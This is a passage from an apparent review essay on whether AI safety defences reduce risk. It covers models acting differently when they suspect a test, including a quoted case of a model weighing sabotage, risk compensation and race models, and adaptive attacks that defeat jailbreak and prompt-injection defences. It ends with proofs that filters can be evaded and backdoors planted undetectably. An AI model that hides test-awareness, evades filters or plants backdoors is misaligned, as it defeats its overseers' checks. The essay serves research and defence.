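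Other explanations are at least as plausible. Many tests are unrealistic, and a more capable model will notice more of the clues. Models also learn about safety research from the text they train on. In a passage of Argon's reasoning that thezvi quotes, the model rejects an act of sabotage because it would become "a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". Even without safety training, Argon could have picked up that idea from articles about AI.

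The published figures can't separate these explanations. OpenAI compared tests with real use, which shows how well the models tell them apart but not where they learned to. A developer could learn more by giving the same tests to copies of a model saved before and after safety training. Outsiders can't run that comparison on a closed model because they have only the finished version.

Even then, the developer would be counting only the suspicions that the model writes down. If a penalty had affected the model's reasoning, as one did by accident in Google's run, the model could stop writing that it suspects a test but still behave differently in tests. The developer would therefore also have to make the tests more realistic and check whether the model's behaviour got worse.

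## Whether a defence that works reduces risk overall

A defence can work, cause no side effects in the model and still increase total harm, because people may use a safer system more often or for more dangerous tasks. It is easy to calculate how much extra use would cancel out a defence's benefit, but much harder to find out whether defences cause that much, and nobody seems to have measured this for AI.

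### How much extra use cancels out a defence

Expected harm is the number of uses multiplied by the chance of harm per use and by the average severity of the harm. Suppose a defence cuts the chance of harm per use by a fraction e, and that as a result use grows by a fraction g and severity by a fraction s. The defence then multiplies expected harm by:

(1 − e) × (1 + g) × (1 + s)

If people ask a chatbot a million questions a day and one answer in 10,000 does harm, there are 100 harmful answers a day. A defence that halves the chance of harm cuts that to 50, and the number would pass 100 again only if people asked more than two million questions a day. If the defence removes 90% of the chance, they would have to ask more than ten million. In general, if a defence removes a fraction e of the chance of harm and the harms stay equally severe, total harm returns to its old level when use reaches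 1/(1 − e) times what it was.

Use and severity can also rise together. With e at 0.5, a 50% rise in either one leaves expected harm lower than before, but a 50% rise in both increases it by 12.5% (0.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 1.125). Severity might rise if a hospital that used a classifier to sort letters started using it to read scans because it now resists tampering.

Developers can easily overestimate e. The printed clothes described earlier fooled a defended detector about fourteen times as often once their designers optimised the pattern against the defence. If a developer measures e as 0.9 and attackers then adapt until it falls to 0.5, the break-even point drops from ten times the former use to twice that use.

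On the other hand, g includes only the growth that the defence causes. If use of a chatbot triples because the price fell, and a defence halves the risk, total harm rises by 50%, but it would have tripled without the defence. Extra use also has benefits, which the formula leaves out, so a rise in total harm doesn't prove that the defence was a mistake.

### Riskier behaviour behind a safeguard

Risk compensation is riskier behaviour that people adopt because a safeguard makes it seem acceptable, such as driving faster because they are wearing a seat belt. Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that American drivers had responded to new car safety rules this way, and that extra pedestrian deaths had cancelled out the lives saved inside cars. But Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*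 (2003), found that wearing seat belts reduced deaths overall, though by less than the US road-safety agency had estimated. They found no significant evidence that belts made people drive more carelessly.

Drivers have a reason to stay careful because they can be hurt in a crash. Many AI developers lack that reason, since a company that deploys a chatbot too early may leave its users to suffer most of the harm. Economists call this moral hazard. It arises when people can shift harm onto others, whereas risk compensation arises when harm becomes less likely. The two could easily occur together with AI, so the reassuring result for seat belts may not carry over.

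Risk compensation is plausible in AI. For example, people might post more photos because a tool like Fawkes seems to protect them. But nobody seems to have compared how people behave with and without an AI defence, as Cohen and Einav did for seat belts.

In his forum post *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* (2025), Wei Dai applies a similar idea to the people who decide when to release a system. He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough to hold back a system until it is solved. For instance, a chatbot that gives out nerve-agent recipes is a much more legible problem than a model that has learned to stop mentioning its shortcuts. Solving a legible problem brings the release forward and leaves less time to work on the problems that leaders don't see. Dai concludes that, in terms of existential risk, work on highly legible problems has low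 or even negative expected value, and that making an obscure problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

One commenter was suspicious of any argument of the form "this improvement is bad because people will respond to it badly", and noted that the standard reply is "good things are good". Dai answered that people who make AI more capable could say the same, since they too hope that others will handle safety. He also anticipated a better objection, which he attributed to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that researchers may have to solve legible problems first to learn what they need for obscure ones. For example, someone who has never made a present-day model follow instructions is unlikely to manage it with a far more capable one.

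The argument also holds only if leaders are willing to delay a release. If a company would release its model in March whether or not anyone had fixed the nerve-agent problem, fixing it prevents some harm without bringing the release forward.

### Races between rivals

Competition gives rivals a reason to give up a safety gain in exchange for more power. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models this mathematically for two states racing to deploy a risky technology, such as AI for weapons or intelligence analysis.

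Each state has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level each round. In every round it can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build (going "all out") or, from level 2, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. More power makes a state more likely to win the race, but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states. At level 3 a state has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster.

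The winner's payoff is 0 and the loser's is minus the "enmity", a number between 0 and 1. In a disaster both get −1, so each state would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster. In one example, enmity is 0.3, one state starts at level 2 and the other at level 1, the chance of moving up is 25% per round, and the weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster. The overall risks in the last column follow from these and the example's other settings:

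| Disaster risk of each all-out attempt | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait; if the laggard catches up, both deploy the weaker version | 4% |
| 18% | The leader deploys the weaker version and the laggard waits; if the laggard catches up, both go all out | 9% |
| 16% | Both go all out from the start | 17% |
| 6% | Both go all out from the start | 6% |

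Safety research that lowers the risk from an all-out attempt from 22% to 16% roughly quadruples the risk of disaster. The laggard, which would have waited at 22%, now prefers to go all out, and the leader responds by doing the same. Even if research cuts the risk from an all-out attempt to 6%, the race is more dangerous than it was at 22%. But once both states are going all out, every further improvement reduces the overall risk.

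In the model, more hostility between states never makes the race safer. But very hostile states will deploy their riskiest version anyway, so safety research is more likely to reduce the danger from them than to tempt them into taking more risk. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back a small safety improvement until they have a large one, or work on making the weaker version safer. They give fully autonomous weapons as a possible case. Major military powers have refrained from fielding these weapons for fear of civilian deaths or accidental escalation, and a modest improvement in safety might be enough to change their minds.

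The model is preliminary, and nobody has tested it against real races. It assumes that both states know the risks exactly and can see each other's progress, and that more money or effort can't speed up that progress. No government could tell a 16% risk of disaster from an 18% one, so the sudden jumps in the table are artificial, though the temptation behind them may be real. Where the model allows several outcomes, the figures describe the safest, and actual rivals might do worse. The main results held in versions with three states, with disasters that mainly hurt whoever causes them, and with no perfectly safe level of knowledge.

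Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that states can see each other's progress. In their model, a state that learns about its rival's progress may compete less if it is far ahead or behind, but cut safety drastically if the race is close. On balance, openness makes the race safer than secrecy, except when even a small lead nearly decides the outcome. How much of a defence's safety gain remains under competition could therefore depend on what rivals know about each other, which its developer can't control.

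### Safety work that makes systems more capable

Safety work can also make a system more capable in general, an effect researchers call a capabilities externality. X-Risk Sheets, the long forms mentioned earlier, include questions for authors about it. A more capable system can do more damage when it fails and will probably attract more users, so both s and g may rise.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked how closely scores on safety tests track general ability. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ability tests, including school maths and medical questions, into one ability score per model. This score was the weighted sum that varied most across the models, and it captured 70.8% of the variation in the test scores. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking by ability matched their ranking on each safety test.

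Two of the tests were common measures of alignment, meaning how well a system does what people want. Scores on MT-Bench, where a language model grades answers to 80 conversational questions, had a 78.7% correlation with ability. The correlation was 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so these alignment tests measured ability about as well as an ability test does. A company could train a larger model, watch both scores rise and announce progress in safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

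These correlations show that the tests can mislead, but not that safety work makes models more capable. They come from comparing finished models, and the more capable models may simply score higher on the tests. To measure an externality, a researcher would have to train the same model with and without the safety method and compare the general ability of the two versions. For classifiers, the evidence in earlier sections suggests the opposite effect, since adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Ren and colleagues also cite methods that made models much more robust without necessarily making them more capable.

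Tests of how models behave give different results from tests of what people prefer. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures models' tendency to take dangerous actions in areas such as cybersecurity, reports that this tendency has little to do with general ability. It measured ability with LMArena, the new name for Chatbot Arena, which a different team had used as a test of alignment in 2024. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 tests, reports that among tests with the same stated subject, ability tests ranked models in similar orders but safety tests often didn't. The study doesn't treat this as a sign of bad tests, because a concept like safety may have many parts.

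The same test can track ability or not, depending on how researchers score it. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran R-Judge, which asks a model whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. When they averaged accuracy on safe and unsafe records, the score correlated at +0.71 with a general knowledge test. When they counted only how often models recognised safe records as safe, the correlation was +0.16. On R-Judge's official score, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models tested.

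The same team found that models with more knowledge did worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models. If that holds more widely, a defence that also made models more capable could make this kind of behaviour more likely. But correlations from so few models are unreliable. Two of the safety tests had an apparent trade-off across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but it disappeared when Wang and colleagues extended the comparison to 18 models.

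### Misuse by users and by owners

Greater control over an AI system helps whoever has the control. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that this creates a trade-off for future AI that surpasses people at practically all intellectual work. Such a system might take power from humanity if it pursues goals of its own, but if it reliably pursues the goals of the people who control it, they could use it to seize power. Alignment makes long and complicated plans for seizing power more feasible, because they require a system that follows instructions.

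This follows only if the system serves some people at the expense of others. A system aligned with everyone's interests would not exploit anyone, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that this removes the problem in principle. They doubt it does in practice, because the techniques work for any goal. A developer can use human ratings to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and someone else can use different ratings to train it to fulfil them. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged in their paper on constitutional AI, which replaces much of the human feedback with a model's feedback, that the method could make it "easier to train pernicious systems".

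What a malicious person can do to a model depends on their access to it. Anyone who can chat with a model can try prompts that get around its safety training. Retraining it requires more access, and altering its internal workings usually requires a copy of the model. Publishing a model gives everyone that copy. A small amount of extra training can then remove the model's refusals without removing the helpfulness that makes it useful for a crime.

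Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the matter "necessarily speculative" and don't recommend giving up on alignment, since it may prevent more harm than it enables. They want alignment papers to include a short assessment of whether the technique could help malicious people. They see robustness research as a likely exception to the trade-off. A robust model is harder to trick into helping with a crime, and robustness keeps its behaviour stable without giving anyone a new way to steer it.

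That exception depends on who the wrongdoer is. Robustness hinders a user who wants to misuse a chatbot, but if the owner of a face recogniser wants to misuse it, robustness hinders the people trying to resist. In *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Albert and colleagues are concerned with the owner, and observe that the organisations deploying face recognition, such as police forces, employers and landlords, usually already have power over the people in the pictures, who often can't opt out.

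A 2019 programme by DARPA, the US military's research agency, called for machine learning that is "safe and incapable of being deceived" without stating who might do the deceiving. The deceiver could be an enemy soldier, but also a photographer who alters pictures of a protest before posting them so that software can't identify the marchers. Similarly, a researcher might have to extract information from a lender's secret model to find out whether it uses race or gender to decide who gets credit. A defence against such extraction protects the lender whether or not it discriminates.

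The break-even formula works only if people agree on what counts as harm, so it can't settle cases like these. When a defended recogniser identifies a masked marcher, the police count it as a success, even though it harms the marcher. An author who reports only how many attacks a defence stops therefore implicitly takes the owner's side. Albert and colleagues suggest building in protections for everyone else, such as mandatory logs of how customers use a system, or a mechanism that disables it when it detects misuse. These protections would work only if the owner couldn't switch them off.

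### "A Climb to Armageddon?"

A more sweeping argument comes from three philosophers. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't stop her from falling. Without the chalk she breaks a few bones, and with it she may die. They argue that AI safety measures could work like the chalk, and they rely on four premises:

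1. A safety failure is certain to happen. (They define this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures increase the power that AI can be expected to have when it first fails.
4. If people expect an action to make things worse, they shouldn't take it.

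On this argument, people shouldn't make AI safer. The argument doesn't apply to every safeguard. Cappelen and colleagues exempt door locks, the sterilising of surgical instruments and checklists for aircraft maintenance, because these don't obviously let anything grow more dangerous. Many of the defences described so far seem more like door locks. For example, training a face recogniser to identify people who wear printed glasses doesn't lead to a system that could kill 10,000 people.

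Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of response. One comes from optimists, who deny that failure is certain because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that every safety measure depends on fallible people and equipment, and that near-perfect safety is much harder to achieve than destruction because it requires precision. If AI itself works on safety, its ability to protect may roughly keep pace with its ability to harm, but an occasional lapse in protection would then do more damage the later it came.

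**Mitigators** want to limit the damage of a failure, as a net under the climber would. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary mitigation, such as antiviral drugs against a virus released by an AI system. But they doubt that mitigation could keep up with very powerful AI, and point out that nothing can undo deaths. They also accept that some measures both prevent and soften a fall, like handles fixed to the rock, and that providing these could be a great idea even if the climber gets higher.

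**Holists** look beyond the first failure. One holist argument is that a serious first failure would teach people more than a minor one. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if safety makes a single climb worse, it makes every climb worse. This reply is weak because it treats the climbs as separate, when learning from one climb changes the next. Another holist argument is that AI's benefits outweigh even a final catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues consider this too uncertain to gamble on.

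A third version assumes that the catastrophe will come whatever anyone does. They compare this to a case in which a terrorist will attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving the village is clearly right, even though it makes the first successful attack bigger. They accept the example but doubt that it fits AI, because disaster may not be inevitable, and AI that seemed safe could attract investment that brings disaster sooner.

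The certainty of failure matters more than the other premises. Suppose an AI system has a 20% chance of catastrophic failure each year, the damage from such a failure grows by 10% a year, and a defence cuts the yearly chance to 10%. If nothing fails in a given year, there is some chance that the danger passes for good, for instance because researchers find a lasting solution or governments stop development. Counting the damage from a failure in the first year as 1, the expected damage is:

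| Chance each year that the danger passes | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.67 | 10.00 |
| 10% | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.48 |

If the danger never passes, failure is certain and the defence makes the expected damage six times as large, because it gives the damage longer to grow. The defence reduces the expected damage if the danger has more than about a 9% chance of passing each year, a threshold that depends only on how fast the damage grows. Damage can't grow forever, and Cappelen and colleagues accept that if it has a maximum, their argument stops applying once AI is powerful enough to cause that much damage.

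Their paper appeared in *Philosophical Studies* in July 2025 and seems to have received no published reply. A LessWrong forum page, *AI safety a climb to Armageddon*, has brief comments. One commenter accepted that the criticism applied to his own alignment proposals, but added that people were rushing ahead even without a promising method. Another objected that the paper overlooks pausing, which he considers the main safety measure that advocates propose. A pause is like persuading the climber to come down, so the third premise does not apply to it.

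### The case for presuming that defences help

Most robustness researchers in 2020 presumed, with some reason, that robustness is good. The direct benefit of a defence has usually been measured, while the harm that might offset it is mostly conjecture. To rebut the presumption, a critic would have to show that the defence caused a large increase in the use of the system or the severity of harm. Making a hospital's classifier resistant to tampering, for example, does not bring the hospital ten times as many patients.

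Withholding a defence reduces harm only if people would then use the system less. If they would use it anyway, as with a chatbot that millions already rely on, they go without protection. This is true even in the race model, where safety research always helps once both states are racing as fast as they can. A defence that only delays a failure still gives researchers time to find a better one.

The benefit of combining several defences can be very hard to offset. If three defences each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, only one attack in 1,000 gets through, and use would have to grow a thousandfold to cancel the benefit. But if the same attacks defeat all three, one in ten still gets through. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines seven ways safety techniques might fail, such as sudden jumps in AI abilities, and warns that techniques with the same weakness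 may fail together.

The presumption is weakest when a partial defence is the reason for deploying a system at all. The system wasn't in use before, so any harm it causes is new. For example, a city might buy driverless buses because their vision software comes with a certificate, and the buses might still have accidents that the certificate doesn't cover. Whether the purchase was wise depends on what the buses replaced and how safe that was, which the certificate's designer is unlikely to know.

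Evidence that a defence reduces risk is also weaker when it comes from a different setting. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, describe how Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem for its 737 MAX airliner had already worked well in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways that pilots didn't know about, and fatal crashes followed. Kroll and colleagues argue that safety is a property of the whole system, including the people and organisations that run it. They consider a robust model necessary for safety but not sufficient.

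Several premises in this dispute are empirical, and nobody has tested them. The sceptics assume that defences cause a lot of extra or riskier use, that leaders hold back systems with problems they can see, and that rival states respond to small changes in risk. "A Climb to Armageddon?" also assumes that catastrophic failure is nearly certain and that safety measures let AI become more powerful before it fails. Those who presume that defences help assume that most of the use would happen anyway. Only the fourth premise about the climber is moral, and no data could settle it.

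Extra use is probably the easiest of these to study. A vendor could give a new defence to a randomly chosen half of its customers, tell them about it, and compare how much each half uses the system over the next year, and for what purposes. That would miss slower effects, such as a police force deciding years later to buy a recogniser it once considered too easy to fool.

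## Why no proof or test covers every attack surface

The break-even calculation depends on how much a defence lowers the chance of harm. Developers can estimate this reduction by testing the defence or, for some defences, prove part of it mathematically. Tests cover only the attacks that someone tried. Proofs cover every attack of a stated kind, including ones nobody has invented yet, but not attacks of other kinds.

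### Tests against known attacks

Suppose a developer tests a chatbot's filter on 300 known attacks and it blocks them all. The developer can be 95% confident that the filter would miss at most about 1% of attacks drawn at random from the same source. But attackers look for whatever the filter misses rather than drawing at random, and they can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 500 attempts would have a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once.

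The designers of a defence have usually seen the known attacks and may have trained the defence on them. A good score against known attacks may then mean only that the defence recognises them.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences for image classifiers from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Standard attacks follow the gradient, the direction of change that most increases the model's error. Seven of the defences made the gradient useless, so standard attacks failed even though changes that fooled the model still existed. Attacks adapted to each defence broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

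Authors then began to test their defences against adaptive attacks, but the attacks they used were often too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose authors had tried to test them this way. Tramèr's team chose the thirteen as instructive examples, so the result doesn't show what share of all defences would fail.

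Language models have repeated the pattern. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get around the model's safeguards. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email. Most of the twelve had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted its attacks to each defence:

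| Kind of defence | Defences | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% for both |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tried |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% for all three |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
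| Checks the attacker isn't meant to know about | Data Sentinel | Every case tried |
| | MELON | 95% |

On a fixed set of attacks, success rates were as low as 1% against the two defences in the first row and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Those figures alone would have badly misled a buyer about how secure the defences were.

The rates in the table can't be used to rank the defences, because the team tested each one on the tasks its designers had used. Some attackers also had a lot of information. The automated attack on the filters received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a public service might not reveal. The 95% rate against MELON is for an attacker who knew how the defence worked, though an attacker who didn't still succeeded 76% of the time.

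The team also ran a competition with more than 500 people. On a selected set of cases, an automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded in every case. A developer who relied on that automated attack would have wrongly judged nearly a third of those cases secure. For image classifiers, though, a simple program usually finds better attacks than a person can.

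Scoring can also make a defence look safer than it is. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, point out that a defence could use the same judge internally and block everything it flags. The defence's measured failure rate would then be zero, however many harmful answers the judge missed. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand for a similar reason.

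Adaptive testing can't rule out every attack either. If a skilled team spends a month attacking a defence and fails, that is much better evidence of robustness than a score on old attacks, but a later attacker may still try something the team didn't think of.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers every change smaller than the certified radius, including changes no tester thought to try. But Cullen and colleagues argue, in the words of their title, that certified robustness "does not (yet) imply model security". Besides the risk that published certificates help attackers, they describe two gaps in what a certificate guarantees.

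A wrong answer can have a certificate. A simple example is a face recogniser that ignores its input and labels three quarters of the noisy copies of any photo "Alice". With σ at 0.5, the smoothing formula gives every photo a certified radius of about 0.34. If the system has to recognise 38 people who appear equally often, it is right about once in 38 times, and all its mistakes have certificates.

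No sensible developer would deploy that recogniser, but attackers can produce the same combination in a useful one. *Breaking certified defenses*, the 2020 paper that introduced the Shadow Attack, compares the average radius for unaltered photos with the radius for altered photos that the model got wrong:

| Images | σ | Average radius, unaltered | Average radius, spoofed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
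| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

According to the paper, the spoofed radii are larger on average. This is true in five of the seven rows, but in the last two they are clearly smaller, possibly in part because the attack was weaker. To save computation, the team tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong answers for each ImageNet photo.

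The radii of genuine and spoofed photos overlap too much for an operator to use the difference in the last row to catch spoofs. If the radii roughly follow bell curves with the spreads the paper reports, a rule that rejected any photo with a radius below 0.8 would reject about a third of genuine photos and accept about a third of spoofed ones. Cullen and colleagues conclude that an operator can reliably act only on a missing certificate.

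The other gap concerns how a certificate measures change. The radius in randomised smoothing is a straight-line distance, called the l2 norm. An attacker may instead make a tiny change to every value in the image, where the natural measure is the largest change to any single value, called the l∞ norm. For an image with d values, an l2 radius of r guarantees only this much per value:

guaranteed change per value = r / √d

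A CIFAR-10 photo has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d is 3,072 and √d is about 55.4. A guarantee with a radius of 0.5 therefore covers any change of up to about 0.009 per value, or 2.3 of 255 brightness steps. Song and colleagues let their attacker shift each pixel by up to 8 steps. On a CIFAR-10 photo, those shifts could add up to a straight-line distance of 1.74, more than three times the radius.

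For a fixed radius, the guarantee covers a smaller change per value as images grow. At 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet, a radius of 0.5 allows a change of only a third of a brightness step when spread evenly across all values. Making every value one step brighter, which nobody would notice, exceeds that radius. The model may still classify the brighter image correctly, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it.

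Other changes fit neither measure. Moving a photo sideways by one pixel or turning it slightly can alter thousands of values, though the picture looks the same to a person. Some researchers have built certificates for other measures, such as the number of edits to a sequence, and a developer could combine several. But even a combination of certificates about inputs would not show whether someone had tampered with the training data or copied the model.

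### Why language models have no agreed bound on inputs

With images, researchers limit the attacker to small changes as a rough way of ensuring that the correct answer stays the same. Replacing a photo of a cat with a photo of a dog changes the model's answer, but that isn't an attack, because the correct answer changed too.

A jailbreak doesn't need to start from any particular input. If a chatbot should never explain how to make a nerve agent, any text that gets it to do so is a successful attack, whether the text resembles an ordinary question or runs to a hundred pages. Rando and colleagues note that researchers therefore have no natural starting point from which to measure a "small" change.

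The number of edits is also a poor measure of how much a request's meaning has changed. Changing one word can reverse the meaning, while someone can rewrite every word and still ask for the same thing. A proof that changing any three words leaves a filter's verdict the same could be correct and still not restrict an attacker who writes a new prompt.

"Harmful" also has no formal definition. A chatbot that repeats a harmful passage the user has just typed produces harmful text but tells the user nothing new. Answers to several separate questions may each be harmless but dangerous when combined. If a model can be downloaded, an attacker can retrain it as well as choose its inputs.

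Researchers could set an artificial limit, such as allowing the attacker to add only a prefix of fixed length. Rando and colleagues favour such narrow problems for scientific work because researchers can measure progress on them. They also report the opposing view that the field has rightly moved on to real attackers, who don't follow such limits. Both views can be right, but a chatbot's operator would learn little about the real problem from a certificate for the narrow one.

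### Proofs that some attacks escape detection

Some theorists have proved that certain defences can't work in general. Their proofs rely on cryptography, the study of how to hide information from anyone with limited computing power.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, apply this to filters. Their main theorem uses a time-lock puzzle, a message that is quick to lock but slow to open. In the standard version, the sender multiplies two large primes to get a number N. To open the message, the recipient must square a number over and over, keeping only the remainder after dividing by N each time. The sender can skip most of this work by using the primes, but there is no known shortcut without them. Extra computers don't help because each step needs the previous result.

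In the proof, a prompt that looks innocent hides a harmful request inside such a puzzle. This is possible because people can word ordinary prompts in many ways. The model runs long enough to solve the puzzle and follow the request. A filter that runs much faster can't solve the puzzle or even detect it.

Two further theorems cover every filter that runs in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length). In both, the model cooperates with the attacker, through either a secret key they share or a public key that the filter can also see. Another theorem covers filters on the model's output, including filters that run longer than the model itself. It applies to harms that are hard to recognise, such as a long business plan that quietly steers a company away from certain clients. According to the paper, an output filter is easy to build when the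 harm is easy to recognise.

Ball and colleagues' theorems support the claim that no filter outside a model works for every possible model, but not their broader conclusion that such filters cannot make a model safe. The proofs use models built to decode hidden requests. Ball and colleagues admit that this is contrived, and they don't show that ordinary training produces such a model, but they argue that contrived flaws have mattered before. In 2016, thieves took more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency) that had seemed purely theoretical.

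The main theorem also wouldn't apply if an operator gave the filter as much running time as the model. The paper objects that a filter that powerful could replace the model. But a filter might run for as long as the model and still be good only at filtering. It would roughly double the computation needed for each answer, which some operators of high-risk systems might accept.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove a similar result about backdoors in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, then sells customers a service that tweaks the last digits of their application so that the model always approves it. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds nothing wrong.

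One version of the proof works for any model. The backdoored model's answer differs from the honest model's only when the input contains a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Someone who can only send inputs and read answers would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two models differ.

In the other version, the bank can inspect everything, including the training data and the model's internal numbers. The company runs the correct training method on the correct data and cheats only in how it chooses the random numbers that start the training. The proof covers two kinds of model, both far simpler than a modern chatbot. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to language models and to networks deliberately made hard to read.

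Undetectable backdoors also limit robustness certificates. Suppose a training method produces perfectly robust classifiers, but an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor through it. The attacker could then make a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example, but which no efficient program can tell from a robust one. An efficient certifier that never issued a false certificate would therefore have to refuse the robust classifier too.

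Randomised smoothing avoids the problem by certifying a different model, which returns the original classifier's majority answer over noisy copies of the input. Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest adding noise as a partial remedy for backdoors. This works if the bank knows roughly how large the tweak to an application can be, but a company that knew how much noise the bank would add could plan a larger tweak.

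Some backdoors can be removed even when they can't be detected. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, 2024) gives methods that provably remove some backdoors without finding them, for tasks where the correct answers follow a suitable mathematical pattern. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies attackers whose backdoor must work for a randomly chosen trigger. With limited computing power, defending against them is easier than learning the task from scratch, but it becomes impossible once the models are rich enough to support obfuscation. Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it still works but nobody can understand it.

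### Whether the 2026 results undermine these proofs

Each proof shows that no such defence exists if a particular piece of cryptography is secure. That security depends on certain problems being hard to solve, and in 2026 AI systems overturned or weakened several assumptions about which problems are hard. The table lists what each proof assumes. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The last two rows give the hard problems that the two simple kinds of backdoored model rely on.

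| What the proof rules out | What it assumes | After the 2026 results |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt filters much faster than the model, and efficient output filters | Time-lock puzzles exist | No direct effect |
| Any polynomial-time prompt filter, if attacker and model share a secret key | One-way functions exist | Stands |
| Any polynomial-time prompt filter, if the model has a public key | Public-key encryption exists | Stands if any one scheme is secure |
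| Finding a backdoor by sending inputs | Secure digital signatures exist | Stands if any one scheme is secure |
| Finding a backdoor by full inspection (random Fourier features) | Continuous Learning With Errors, a lattice problem, is hard | Apparently unaffected |
| Finding a backdoor by full inspection (one-hidden-layer networks) | Sparse PCA or planted clique, problems of finding a hidden pattern in random data, are hard | Not addressed |

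In October, OpenAI published a proof that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* explains that the new algorithm is faster than exponential but not polynomial. The filter proofs assume only that no polynomial-time program can break the cryptography, so the algorithm doesn't affect them.

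On 30 November, Anthropic released four papers on lattices, the regular grids of points in many dimensions that underlie much of the newest encryption. One paper contains a quantum algorithm for some problems on structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes encryption more efficient. Running the attack would take a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). A group of outside cryptographers quoted in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* reported no improvement in quantum attacks on unstructured lattices, and said other findings in the release strengthened the case for unstructured lattices.

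The backdoor proof uses unstructured lattices, so its assumption seems at least as safe as before. This is an inference from how the problems are defined, since neither Anthropic nor the cryptographers mentioned backdoors in AI models.

In early December, the US National Security Agency warned of weaknesses that AI companies had reported privately. According to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, the warning concerned a different discovery from Anthropic's published one, and its significance was unclear. The discovery might affect signature or encryption schemes now in use, but the proofs require only that one secure scheme of each type exists, even if nobody uses it yet.

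If one of these assumptions failed, the proof that a filter can't work would no longer apply, but defenders of AI systems would still have to find one that does. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, adds that weakening an assumption doesn't necessarily break the schemes built on it.

### How the surfaces add up

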